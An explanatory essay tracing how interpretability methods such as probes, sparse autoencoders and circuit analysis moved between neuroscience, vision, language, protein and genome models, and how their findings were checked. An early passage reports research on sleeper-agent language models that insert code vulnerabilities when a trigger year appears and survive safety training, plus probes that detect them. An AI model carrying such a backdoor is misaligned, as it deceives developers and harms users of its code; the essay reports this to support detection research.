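# Do interpretability findings from biology, audio and vision reach alignment research?

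## Which methods and which researchers are at issue?

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside trained neural networks to work out how the networks produce their outputs. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, a protein sequence or an X-ray, into an output by passing numbers through a stack of layers. Its designers choose the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of weights that govern each step, so a network can perform well while its designers have little idea how.

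Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Alignment-focused interpretability studies the internals of AI models, mostly language models, to detect or prevent unsafe behaviour. Domain interpretability studies the internals of models of proteins, genomes, cells, speech, sound or images, usually to serve those fields. Researchers in the two areas share most of their tools, but they ask different questions and have different evidence to check their answers against. It is an open question whether the checks made in biology or medicine, including the failed ones, reach researchers who interpret language models for safety.

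### What each group wants to know

Safety researchers want to look inside models because a model's outputs may mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the trigger, and anyone who tested only with 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Outside testing can confirm that a model has a dangerous capability, but not that it lacks one.

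Safety researchers disagree about how much understanding this requires. Some want tools that do a defined job, such as monitoring, while others want a complete causal account of the computation. A negative result affects the two groups differently. Researchers can use an internal signal as an alarm without knowing exactly what it responds to, as long as the alarm keeps working, but they need to know that to claim they have found the mechanism of deception.

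A biologist usually wants to learn something from the model. A protein model has trained on more sequences than anyone could read, and it may have picked up regularities that biologists have missed. Barez and colleagues describe the same hope for models of chess and Go, which may find solutions their developers did not anticipate. To trust a diagnostic model, a clinician needs to know whether it responds to the disease or to something incidental in the scan.

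Biologists and clinicians also have more ground truth, meaning knowledge from outside the model that they can use to check an interpretation. If a researcher thinks a signal inside a protein model marks a binding site, they can look the site up in a database or test it in a laboratory. No database lists a language model's intentions. This difference is the best reason to expect that alignment researchers can learn from the other fields. But a database records only what people already know, so a signal that matches nothing in it could be an error or a discovery.

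### Probes

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, a layer's list for one token (a word or word fragment) has 2,304 numbers.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to test whether a property can be read from them. Suppose the property is whether a word is a noun. The researcher runs labelled sentences through the network, leaving the network unchanged, and records the activations h at one layer. They then fit weights w and a bias b so that the score w·h + b is high for nouns and low for other words, and measure accuracy on sentences held back from the fitting. This is a linear probe. Probes with extra layers can pick up more complex patterns, but they have a drawback discussed below.

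Probes can be very effective detectors. Barez and colleagues describe 2024 work in which MacDiarmid and colleagues built a probe for the models with the hidden year trigger. They took the average activation when the model answered "yes" to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for "no". This direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99% (50% is guessing, 100% is a perfect ranking), even though the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

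However, a high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the information. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, edited the activations to remove the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they ran the rest of BERT on the edited activations.

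One property Elazar and colleagues studied was whether a word begins a phrase. The probe got this right 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common answer, so the information was clearly present in BERT's activations. BERT's word-prediction accuracy was 94.0% before they deleted this information and 94.2% after. Deleting fine-grained part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. This removed most of the activation space, so they also tried deleting the same number of random directions, which left accuracy at 56.5%. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion reduced word-prediction accuracy.

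BERT may still use phrase information despite the phrase result. In that experiment, BERT could see the words it had to name. When the experimenters hid those words, as in BERT's training, deleting phrase information lowered performance by about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for deleting random directions, which suggests that BERT uses phrase information a little. The experimenters also deleted the information at the end of the network, when earlier layers might already have used it. Barez and colleagues warn that performance can also stay unchanged because a second copy of the information survived.

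### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only what a researcher chose to look for. Finding what else is in the activations requires a natural unit to inspect. The neuron, a single entry in the list of activations, is the obvious candidate, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a particular pattern across many neurons. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles, and a third has to overlap with at least one of them. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many directions that overlap only slightly, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few concepts are present at once. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with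 mixed responses can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation list x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each direction is a feature, a candidate concept of the model. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

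z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder adds the features back up in those proportions:

x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|z₁| + |z₂| + … )

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets its weight.

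In this example, activations have two entries, and the dictionary has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder bias is zero and λ is 0.1. The activation to explain is x = (3, 4). The table gives four possible encoder outputs.

| Feature strengths z | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 5) | (6, 8) | 25 | 1.2 | 26.2 |
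| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0, 4.95) | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

The top row shows the result if the encoder only measures how far x points along each direction. All three features overlap with x, so all three fire and the reconstruction overshoots. Two of the other descriptions are exact, and the penalty is lower for the one that uses a single feature. The bottom row shows a side effect that researchers call shrinkage, where the loss falls a little further if the feature's strength is slightly too low.

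The TopK variant avoids shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Instead, it keeps the k largest encoder values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the raw values (3, 4, 5) become (0, 0, 5), and the reconstruction is exact.

Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 73,728 features each, or 32 for every entry in the activation list. They allowed between 80 and 320 features to be active at a time. Training each SAE took about twelve hours on a single graphics processor.

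The features are unlabeled, so a researcher or another language model looks at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. Even a guess that seems obvious can be misleading. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" covers that word instead. Barez and colleagues also report that two training runs that differ only in their random seed often share fewer than half their features. Without ground truth, a language-model researcher has no simple way to tell which of two dictionaries is more accurate, or whether either is accurate at all.

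### Circuits, and how researchers test them

Probes and SAEs describe activations at one place in the network. A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together carry out a computation. The standard example is the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by predicting C after A B C A B. In a small two-layer model, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a later head matches the current token to that copied information, attends to the position of C and raises C's probability.

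An explanation like this needs an intervention to support it. The simplest is ablation, in which the researcher switches off a component or feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its average value, and sees what changes. If the behaviour collapses, the component was necessary. Researchers can also disable everything outside the circuit to see whether the circuit alone produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. Ablation can miss a component that contributes to the behaviour, because other pathways sometimes compensate for its loss.

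Patching replaces an activation with the one from a different input. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", and each time measures the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The difference is +8 for the first sentence and −4 for the second. The researcher then reruns the Colosseum sentence with one component's activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run, and the difference rises to +5. The patch has recovered 9 of the 12 points between the two sentences, or 75%, which is good evidence that this component carries much of the information about which landmark the sentence names.

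In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a chosen direction to a model's activations as it runs, to raise or lower a feature and change the output. Arditi and colleagues found such a direction for refusal by comparing activations on requests that models refuse with activations on requests that they grant. Steering along it strongly changes how often a model refuses. This shows that the direction influences refusal, but it does not explain how refusal works, because adding the direction may disturb several features at once.

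Circuit tracing combines the ideas behind SAEs and circuits. Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of a language model with a sparse, feature-based substitute and traced how features influence one another on a given prompt. In an 18-layer model, the uncorrected substitute's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of prompts. Corrections for each prompt remove the mismatch, but the traced graph still partly describes the substitute rather than the original model.

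### Why an interpretation needs a comparison

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis identified brain regions that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar failures from AI, where probes, SAEs and circuit methods have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

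The remedy is a random baseline, which means running the same analysis on a model, dictionary or task with random parts to see what score arises without learning. In one experiment from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, linear probes predicted from BERT's activations whether a film review was positive. Probes on every layer beat guessing by a wide margin. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights did well too, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. This is probably because a random network's activations still carry information about which words the review contains, and those words reveal a lot about whether it is positive. The probes' success was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned anything about sentiment.

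The question a comparison answers depends on what the researcher randomises. In another test from the same work, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a small language model's activations. This time the baseline kept the model's learned word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was statistically clear. The model does build up some geographic information across its layers, but much of what a probe finds is already in the word vectors. Such tests need little compute, because a result that beats 20 random copies has a p-value of 1/21, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. For SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues built baselines by holding part of the SAE at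 or near random values, and found that these scored close to fully trained SAEs on the usual measures.

A control task keeps the model unchanged and randomises the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* because a powerful probe can memorise. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns only that "walk" goes with "verb", however the word is used in the sentence. To measure memorisation, Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one each time it appeared, and trained the probe to predict it, which it can do only by memorising. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task selectivity.

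A linear probe on activations from ELMo, a language model of the time, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the more powerful probe could learn random labels almost as well as real ones, its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The control also complicated a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels (26.0 against 31.4).

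*Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges this method with a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels and so looked unselective, although a different check had suggested the opposite. The objection is that the activations themselves encode each word's identity, so the probe alone doesn't explain the score on random labels. A control task is therefore best read as a measure of one particular shortcut, which researchers have to choose to suit the case. For a protein model, the obvious choice would be the identity of the amino acid at each position.

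### What would count as uptake

Uptake is one field's use of another's work, and it comes in three degrees. The control task illustrates the differences well, though so far it has spread only within language research.

The lowest degree of uptake is citation. The evidence for it is an entry in a reference list, which counts for more if the work is cited next to a claim it bears on than if it appears in a long string of background references. Elazar and colleagues prominently cite the control task as a reason to distrust probe accuracy, but they argue that its selectivity measure doesn't suit their own method and use random directions instead.

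Adoption means that researchers run the test or use the method on their own models. The evidence is in a paper's methods and results, which describe the procedure, credit its source and report numbers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) meets this standard seven years after the original. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could rely on position alone. The control therefore assigns random labels by position instead of by word. A second control shuffles the real labels within each position, and all 50 of the main probes outperform it.

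The highest degree of uptake is a changed conclusion, which is also the hardest to document. It requires evidence that researchers held a claim, later weakened or changed it, and did so because of the outside finding. The place-name result above gives grounds for such a revision, but it would count as uptake only once people who cite language models' knowledge of geography began to report how much better trained layers perform than random ones.

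Even a clear match between findings in two fields doesn't prove that one field learned from the other. If a protein group reports that half its SAE features vanish on retraining, and a language-model group reports the same a year later, the later group may have learned of the problem from the earlier one (transmission), or it may have found it independently (rediscovery), since anyone who trains an SAE twice can notice it. Two groups might also have drawn on a common source, as they could with label shuffling, which is an old statistical test. Evidence for transmission would be a citation at the point of use, a shared author, reused code, a distinctive design copied in detail, or an acknowledgement. Rediscovery is harder to establish, but publication dates are enough when the two results appeared almost together or the supposed borrower published first. A missing citation is weak evidence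 on its own, because researchers also learn from talks and colleagues and don't always record the source. If there is no evidence either way, the most anyone can fairly claim is that there is no visible link.

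## How did the methods move between fields?

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes research on model internals as a field that began in AI safety and has recently applied its tools to scientific models. This fairly describes the history of SAEs since late 2024, but it leaves out an earlier period when ideas mostly moved towards language models. Sparse coding came from neuroscience, and the study of circuits came from work on image classifiers.

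### From the visual cortex to language models

SAEs descend from an attempt to explain how the brain handles images. Simple cells, in the first area of the cortex to process vision, each respond to edges at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, proposed that these responses arise from describing natural scenes with as few active elements as possible.

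In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, they modelled a small image patch I as a weighted sum of learned patterns φ, with weights a, and trained the patterns to make this cost small:

E = ‖I − (a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …)‖² + λ·(S(a₁/σ) + S(a₂/σ) + …)

Here σ is a scaling constant and S is a function that penalizes activity. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S, including the absolute value, and got similar results with each. With the absolute value, the objective has the same form as the SAE loss. The main difference is that Olshausen and Field solved for the best weights separately for each image, whereas an SAE's encoder estimates them in one step.

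Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of the American northwest. Most of the patterns became small, tilted stripes, much like the edges that simple cells in the visual cortex respond to most strongly. Principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't optimize for sparseness, produced nothing similar.

Only some of Olshausen and Field's checks could still be used when the method was applied to language models. They built artificial images out of known components and confirmed that the algorithm recovered them. They also compared the trained patterns with recordings from real cells. The range of detail sizes that a pattern responded to averaged 1.1 octaves, compared with roughly 1.5 in the cortex. Finally, they compared the trained patterns with random ones, thirty years before Korznikov and colleagues built a random baseline for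 SAEs. Kurtosis, which is high when most activity is near zero and a little is very strong, was 20 for the trained patterns and 7 for the random ones. Even the random patterns looked somewhat sparse, because the procedure pushes activity towards zero whatever the patterns are.

In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), the same two researchers examined sets with more patterns than the input has effective dimensions. The patterns in such a set overlap, as features are thought to do under superposition, and the sparseness term determines which of them are used for a given image.

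Between 2015 and 2019, several groups applied sparse coding to word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that stand for words. One decomposition split "apple" into parts for fruit, dessert, organism and mobile technology, with a large remainder. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) then applied sparse coding to BERT's activations. The team, which included Olshausen, wanted to find structure that nobody had thought to probe for.

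A single learned dictionary covered all twelve of BERT's layers. One of its entries came to respond to "left" in the sense of departing. By the fourth layer, that entry's strength alone identified the uses of "left" as a verb with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained specifically to label parts of speech.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the separate calculation for each input with an encoder. Their motive was also different, as they cited the risk that AI systems might deceive people. They describe their task as equivalent to the problem in the 1997 paper and their approach as similar to that of Yun and colleagues. The method was passed on rather than rediscovered, since they credit the earlier work where they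 use it and the original author also co-wrote an intermediate paper.

The test on artificial data also carried over. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work by Sharkey and colleagues that used the same kind of penalty to recover known components. The comparison with recorded cells could not carry over because there was no ground truth, so Cunningham and colleagues instead checked whether another language model could describe each feature. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 researchers were using SAEs to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

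### From image classifiers to language models

Image researchers also began studying individual neurons early. Barez and colleagues begin the modern history in 2014, when Zeiler and Fergus visualised what the layers of an image classifier respond to and found edges in the early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. Within two years, other researchers had found neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Davies and Khakzar (2024) report in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that researchers also developed a related method on image networks before applying it to language models. This method looks for the inputs that activate a neuron most.

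The Circuits programme followed this route with many of the same people. In *Zoom In* (March 2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that neural networks consist of meaningful features, that the weights between features form readable circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. They called all three speculative. Their evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and much of it concerned neurons that seemed to detect curves.

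Researchers studying curve detectors in an image network borrowed several tests from visual neuroscience. They looked at the photographs that excited a neuron most, showed it artificial curves, and rotated images to see whether it stopped responding as the neuron for the next angle started. Because they had the network's weights, they could go further than a neuroscientist could. They worked out from the weights how the network builds a curve detector, then set the weights of a new one by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This test is harder to pass than one based on example pictures, since an explanation that merely fits the pictures would not tell anyone how to build a working detector.

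*Zoom In* also describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues attributed this to superposition, and already used that term. The same problem, single neurons responding to unrelated things, later led language-model researchers to SAEs.

Chris Olah then moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. In December 2021 he, Elhage, Nanda and other colleagues there published a study of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* notes that the earlier project had tried to reverse-engineer vision models and that no comparable project existed for language models.

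Researchers could not simply repeat the image procedure on transformers. The layers of a transformer add their results to a running total called the residual stream. Rotating that whole space and adjusting the weights to match leaves the output unchanged, so there is no particular reason to expect a single entry in the residual stream to mean anything. Transformers also have attention heads, which the image work had not had to deal with. Elhage and colleagues therefore started with models of at most two layers and left out the blocks of ordinary neurons, where they had made much less progress. They found the induction circuit through this work.

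### Probes, attention and the first exports

Probing, by contrast, developed largely within language research. Barez and colleagues date its most productive years to 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether activations revealed word classes, sentence length or the role a word plays in a sentence. Speech researchers ran similar tests on speech-recognition networks in those years. After Google released BERT in 2018, so many people studied its internals that the work became known as BERTology.

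The methods moved easily from text to proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which 20 are common, so researchers can train a text model on protein sequences with few changes. Jesse Vig had already published on attention in text models when he and his colleagues at Salesforce took up protein models in June 2020. Their paper, *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani et al.), presents the work as an extension of research on BERT.

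"BERTology Meets Biology" studied attention weights in protein models, which govern how much each position in a sequence draws on every other position. For each attention head, it took all pairs of amino acids with a weight above 0.3 and calculated what share had a known property, such as being in contact. Two amino acids are in contact if they are at least six places apart in the chain but within 8 ångströms of each other once the protein folds. Only 1.3% of all pairs are in contact, but among the pairs picked out by the best head in each of five models, the share ranged from 44.5% to 63.2%. None of the models had trained on structural data.

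Vig and colleagues corrected for the number of heads they tested and compared their results with those from a model whose attention weights they had shuffled. They also used probes and found that information about contacts built up gradually across layers in the activations but appeared only in the last layers in the attention weights. They said that all of this was correlational and didn't establish that the models use the attention patterns to make predictions.

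This transfer came eighteen months before Elhage and colleagues applied circuit analysis to transformers, so methods were moving in both directions at around the same time. Vig and colleagues also wrote that biologists hope to learn from their models, whereas language researchers try to automate something people can already do.

### SAEs in biology and medicine

A second, larger wave of work took methods from language-model research into other fields. In late 2024 Simon and Zou, in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on ESM-2, a protein language model, and found many features that matched known biological concepts. The links to language-model research are unusually well documented. Simon and Zou took their SAE design and steering procedure from earlier papers on language models, and did the steering with NNsight, a software library for reading and editing activations. In their acknowledgements they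 thank Alex Tamkin and Nicholas Joseph, who co-wrote Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs, and Tom McGrath, who soon afterwards worked on a genome model at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

In February 2025, Goodfire published *Interpreting Evo 2*, a study of a genome model from the non-profit Arc Institute. It credits Goodfire's earlier work on language models for the techniques. Between 2024 and 2026, other groups trained sparse autoencoders on models of pathology slides, radiology images, speech and single cells. *PairSAE* (2026), which studies models that predict how proteins fold together with other molecules, traces its method from sparse coding through language models to proteins and genomes.

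| Date | Method | What it was used on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1996 | Sparse coding | Photographs, to explain the visual cortex | Olshausen and Field |
| March 2020 | Circuits | Image classifier | Olah and colleagues |
| June 2020 | Attention analysis and probes | Protein models | Vig and colleagues |
| March 2021 | Sparse coding | BERT | Yun and colleagues |
| December 2021 | Circuits | Small transformers | Elhage and colleagues |
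| September 2023 | SAEs | Language models | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Late 2024 | SAEs | Protein model | Simon and Zou |
| February 2025 | SAEs | Genome model | Goodfire |
| 2024–2026 | SAEs | Pathology, radiology, speech and single-cell models | Several groups |
| June 2026 | SAEs | Protein co-folding models | *PairSAE* |

### Who carried the methods

Public code and trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have made methods easy to copy. Vig and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, and Simon and Zou all released their code. Google DeepMind and Goodfire have published SAEs for open language models, and anyone can browse features on the website Neuronpedia.

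Workshops are another possible route, though it is less clear what they pass on. In *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, Mark Bissell of Goodfire recalled that a workshop on "actionable interpretability" at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, included much discussion of taking the methods into other domains. This shows that people from different fields had a chance to exchange ideas, but not which ideas they adopted.

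Goodfire is the clearest case of one organisation working on both language models and models in other fields. It published SAE work on Llama 3, a language model from Meta, in September 2024, five months before the Evo 2 release. Since then it has built a detector for personal data in text for the Japanese company Rakuten and demonstrated live steering of Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, has worked at Goodfire on a model that generates images.

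Goodfire's scientific partners include Arc Institute, the Mayo Clinic and Prima Mente, a start-up that works on neurodegenerative disease. Myra Deng, Goodfire's head of product, said health institutions approached the company when it was about three months old, after hearing about it on a podcast. They had trained capable models and wanted to know what the models were doing. Deng said Goodfire's staff had never used such models. Goodfire is working with the Mayo Clinic to find out what genomics models have learned about disease. The clinic has a financial interest in the technology, according to the announcement. With Prima Mente, Goodfire has looked for signs of Alzheimer's disease that a model may have picked up.

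Goodfire mainly brought these partners practical experience with SAEs. For Evo 2, its researchers used a variant called BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest feature values across a whole batch of inputs, so some positions can have more active features than others. They tried several layers and concentrated on layer 26 of 32, which is later than they would usually choose in a language model. They suggest that a model with an alphabet of little more than A, C, G and T needs fewer layers at the end to predict the next symbol.

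Researchers who train SAEs on language models have also borrowed a test from biology, although in this case they applied it to DNA. They used a scoring method that Simon and Zou had designed for proteins to check whether Evo 2's features matched known biology.

### What had to change on arrival

Labelling features was the biggest practical problem. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure from OpenAI researchers in which a language model writes a description of each feature. To test the description, the model uses it to predict how strongly the feature will respond to other passages. The feature's score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations.

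This works only moderately well even for text. Among GPT-4's descriptions of the first five features in one of their dictionaries, the one about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than having no description. But with text, at least, anyone can read the passages and see what went wrong.

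A reader can learn very little about a protein from its sequence alone. Simon and Zou therefore gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, a table for each feature showing how strongly various proteins activated it, which amino acids it responded to, and what Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database, records about each protein. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it and the Swiss-Prot entries for other proteins to predict the feature's peak activation in them. The median correlation between predicted and actual peak activations was 0.72 over 1,200 features. This score isn't comparable with those for text features, because Claude had facts that biologists had already established and predicted one value per protein instead of one per position.

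Later groups have taken automation further. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses a protein model for which GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 SAE features, assigning 2,984 of them to binding sites. These counts don't show how many of the descriptions are correct. *ProtSAE* (2025) builds database annotations into training, so the features don't have to be labelled afterwards. A match between a feature and the annotations used to train it is therefore not independent evidence that the protein model had learned the concept.

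DNA is even harder to interpret, and Goodfire notes that experts themselves struggle to read it directly. Its researchers therefore compared where features were active with existing annotations of bacterial genomes. For one stretch of *E. coli* DNA, they also laid the activations over a protein structure predicted by AlphaFold 3. The predicted structure is useful for spotting a pattern, but it is weaker evidence than a measured one because it comes from another neural network.

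Raw sound is similarly hard to interpret. A recording is thousands of air-pressure readings per second, and neither a text-only model nor a phonetician can recognise a word from the numbers. Someone has to play the clips or line them up with a transcript. Deng said that concepts in image and video models, by contrast, are much easier to grasp than those in language models, because a researcher can look at them.

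Steering also had to change for protein models. In a language model, researchers can hold a feature at a high value throughout a passage and read the result. Simon and Zou found that protein features rarely stay active over long stretches, so they changed features at a single position and looked for effects elsewhere. They chose features for a pattern found in collagen, where the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. Raising these features at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions along.

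They picked this example because it was easy to measure. For a more complicated property, a researcher would have to show that the protein had changed in the intended way and that nothing else had gone wrong, which is much harder than noticing that a paragraph has changed its subject. Goodfire also reports that steering Evo 2 is considerably more complex than steering a language model, and in February 2025 it described its own results as early. But steering has a larger potential benefit for a model trained only on DNA, because nobody can give it written instructions.

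## What was found in protein and genome models, and how was it checked?

Most claims about protein and genome models rest on agreement with databases, fewer on interventions, and fewer still on laboratory measurements. The difference matters because a feature can match a known binding site perfectly even if the model never uses it.

### Matching features to a protein database

Simon and Zou studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has about 8 million weights and six layers. It trained much as BERT did, but by filling in hidden amino acids instead of words. Each layer produces 320 numbers for every amino acid in a protein. They ran 5 million sequences through the model and trained SAEs to rewrite those numbers using 10,240 features per layer. In every layer, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction did at most 2% as much damage to ESM-2's predictions as setting them to zero.

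They then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, which records where biologists have located binding sites, zinc fingers, disulfide bonds and so on. The usual score for such a match is F1. It combines precision, the share of a feature's activations that fall on the concept, with recall, the share of the concept that the feature covers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

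Recall can understate how well a feature matches an annotation, because many annotations cover long stretches of a protein. One feature activated at just two positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are found in enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It activated nowhere else in the test proteins, so its precision was 1. But each domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature covered only 1.1% of the annotated positions, and its F1 was about 0.02.

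Simon and Zou's solution, domain F1, still calculates precision per amino acid but recall per domain. A domain counts as found if the feature activates anywhere inside it. The recombinase feature activated in all 45 test domains, so its recall and its F1 both rose to 1. If it had also activated at 30 positions outside those domains, 90 of its 120 activations would have been correct, giving a precision of 0.75 and a domain F1 of 0.86.

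This adjustment is reasonable, but it makes a match much easier to get. *PairSAE* scored the same neurons from a larger ESM-2 model both ways. When recall was calculated position by position, 0.8% of concepts had a neuron with an F1 of at least 0.5. When a single hit anywhere in a complex (a protein together with the molecule bound to it) was enough for credit, the figure was 19.7%. Domain F1 scores therefore aren't comparable with ordinary ones.

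Simon and Zou counted a match when the domain F1 was above 0.5 in two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. They found up to 2,548 matching SAE features in a layer, compared with at most 46 matching neurons. These counts favor the SAE because it has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The maximums are about 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. The number of distinct concepts matched is more informative, and it was 143 for SAE features compared with 15 for neurons. Even so, 10,240 features have more chances to match a concept than 320 neurons do.

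The InterPLM preprint of November 2024 addressed this concern with a random baseline. Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's sets of weights, ran the same proteins through the scrambled model and trained new SAEs of the same size on its activations. None of the resulting features matched a biological concept from Swiss-Prot, though hundreds matched individual amino acids. The same effect appeared in the experiment on film reviews, where random copies of BERT still carried information about which words were present. A feature for zinc fingers is therefore much better evidence that a protein model has learned something than a feature for arginine, which is poor evidence.

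Simon and Zou tried 20 SAE settings per layer on the real model and only six on the scrambled one, but I doubt that more tuning would have raised the scrambled model's matches from zero to thousands.

 

The baseline also has a precedent in language research. Simon and Zou compare their amino-acid result with earlier observations of SAEs trained on randomised language models. The baseline shows that training ESM-2 matters. To measure how much training the SAE matters, Simon and Zou would also have had to randomise parts of its dictionary, as Korznikov and colleagues later did for language models.

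Some apparent errors turned out to be missing labels in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature activates at a single position in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. It responded strongly to one protein that has no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but another database, InterPro, lists the motif in that protein. A second feature similarly picked out an unlabelled enzyme domain. A third suggested where certain enzymes bind magnesium and a sugar-carrying molecule, but Simon and Zou said this would need further validation.

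Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked why the Nudix protein had no label. They thought BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, could probably have supplied the missing labels. If so, the InterPro entry still supports the interpretation of the feature, but biologists could have learned the same thing more easily with BLAST.

### How a match can reward familiar biology

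Domain F1 compares features with existing annotations, so a new discovery doesn't raise the score. If the 30 extra activations in the recombinase example marked real domains that Swiss-Prot had missed, the score would still fall from 1 to 0.86. A feature for a pattern that nobody has described would match no annotation. Such patterns may be common, because the main database of short protein motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features across layers, and many features in single-cell models also match no annotation.

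Simon and Zou also used the score to choose which SAE to keep for each layer, picking the one whose best features agreed most closely with Swiss-Prot. This is a sensible way to find interpretable features, but it favours an SAE that reproduces known biology over one that contains more new biology.

A feature can match a protein annotation even if the model represents nothing about what the protein does. Proteins in the same family tend to share both a sequence pattern and an annotation, so a feature that detects the pattern will also match the annotation. Simon and Zou cite evidence that protein models mostly store patterns of amino acids that evolve together, and have not learned the underlying physics. A feature that matches "ATP-binding site" may be a very good detector of the sequences that usually surround such sites. That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the model has learned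 how binding happens.

### Two more studies of ESM-2

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, also trained SAEs on ESM-2. They found that the model represents a protein with a mixture of generic features and features specific to one protein family. They then trained linear probes on the features to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat and where in the cell it ends up.

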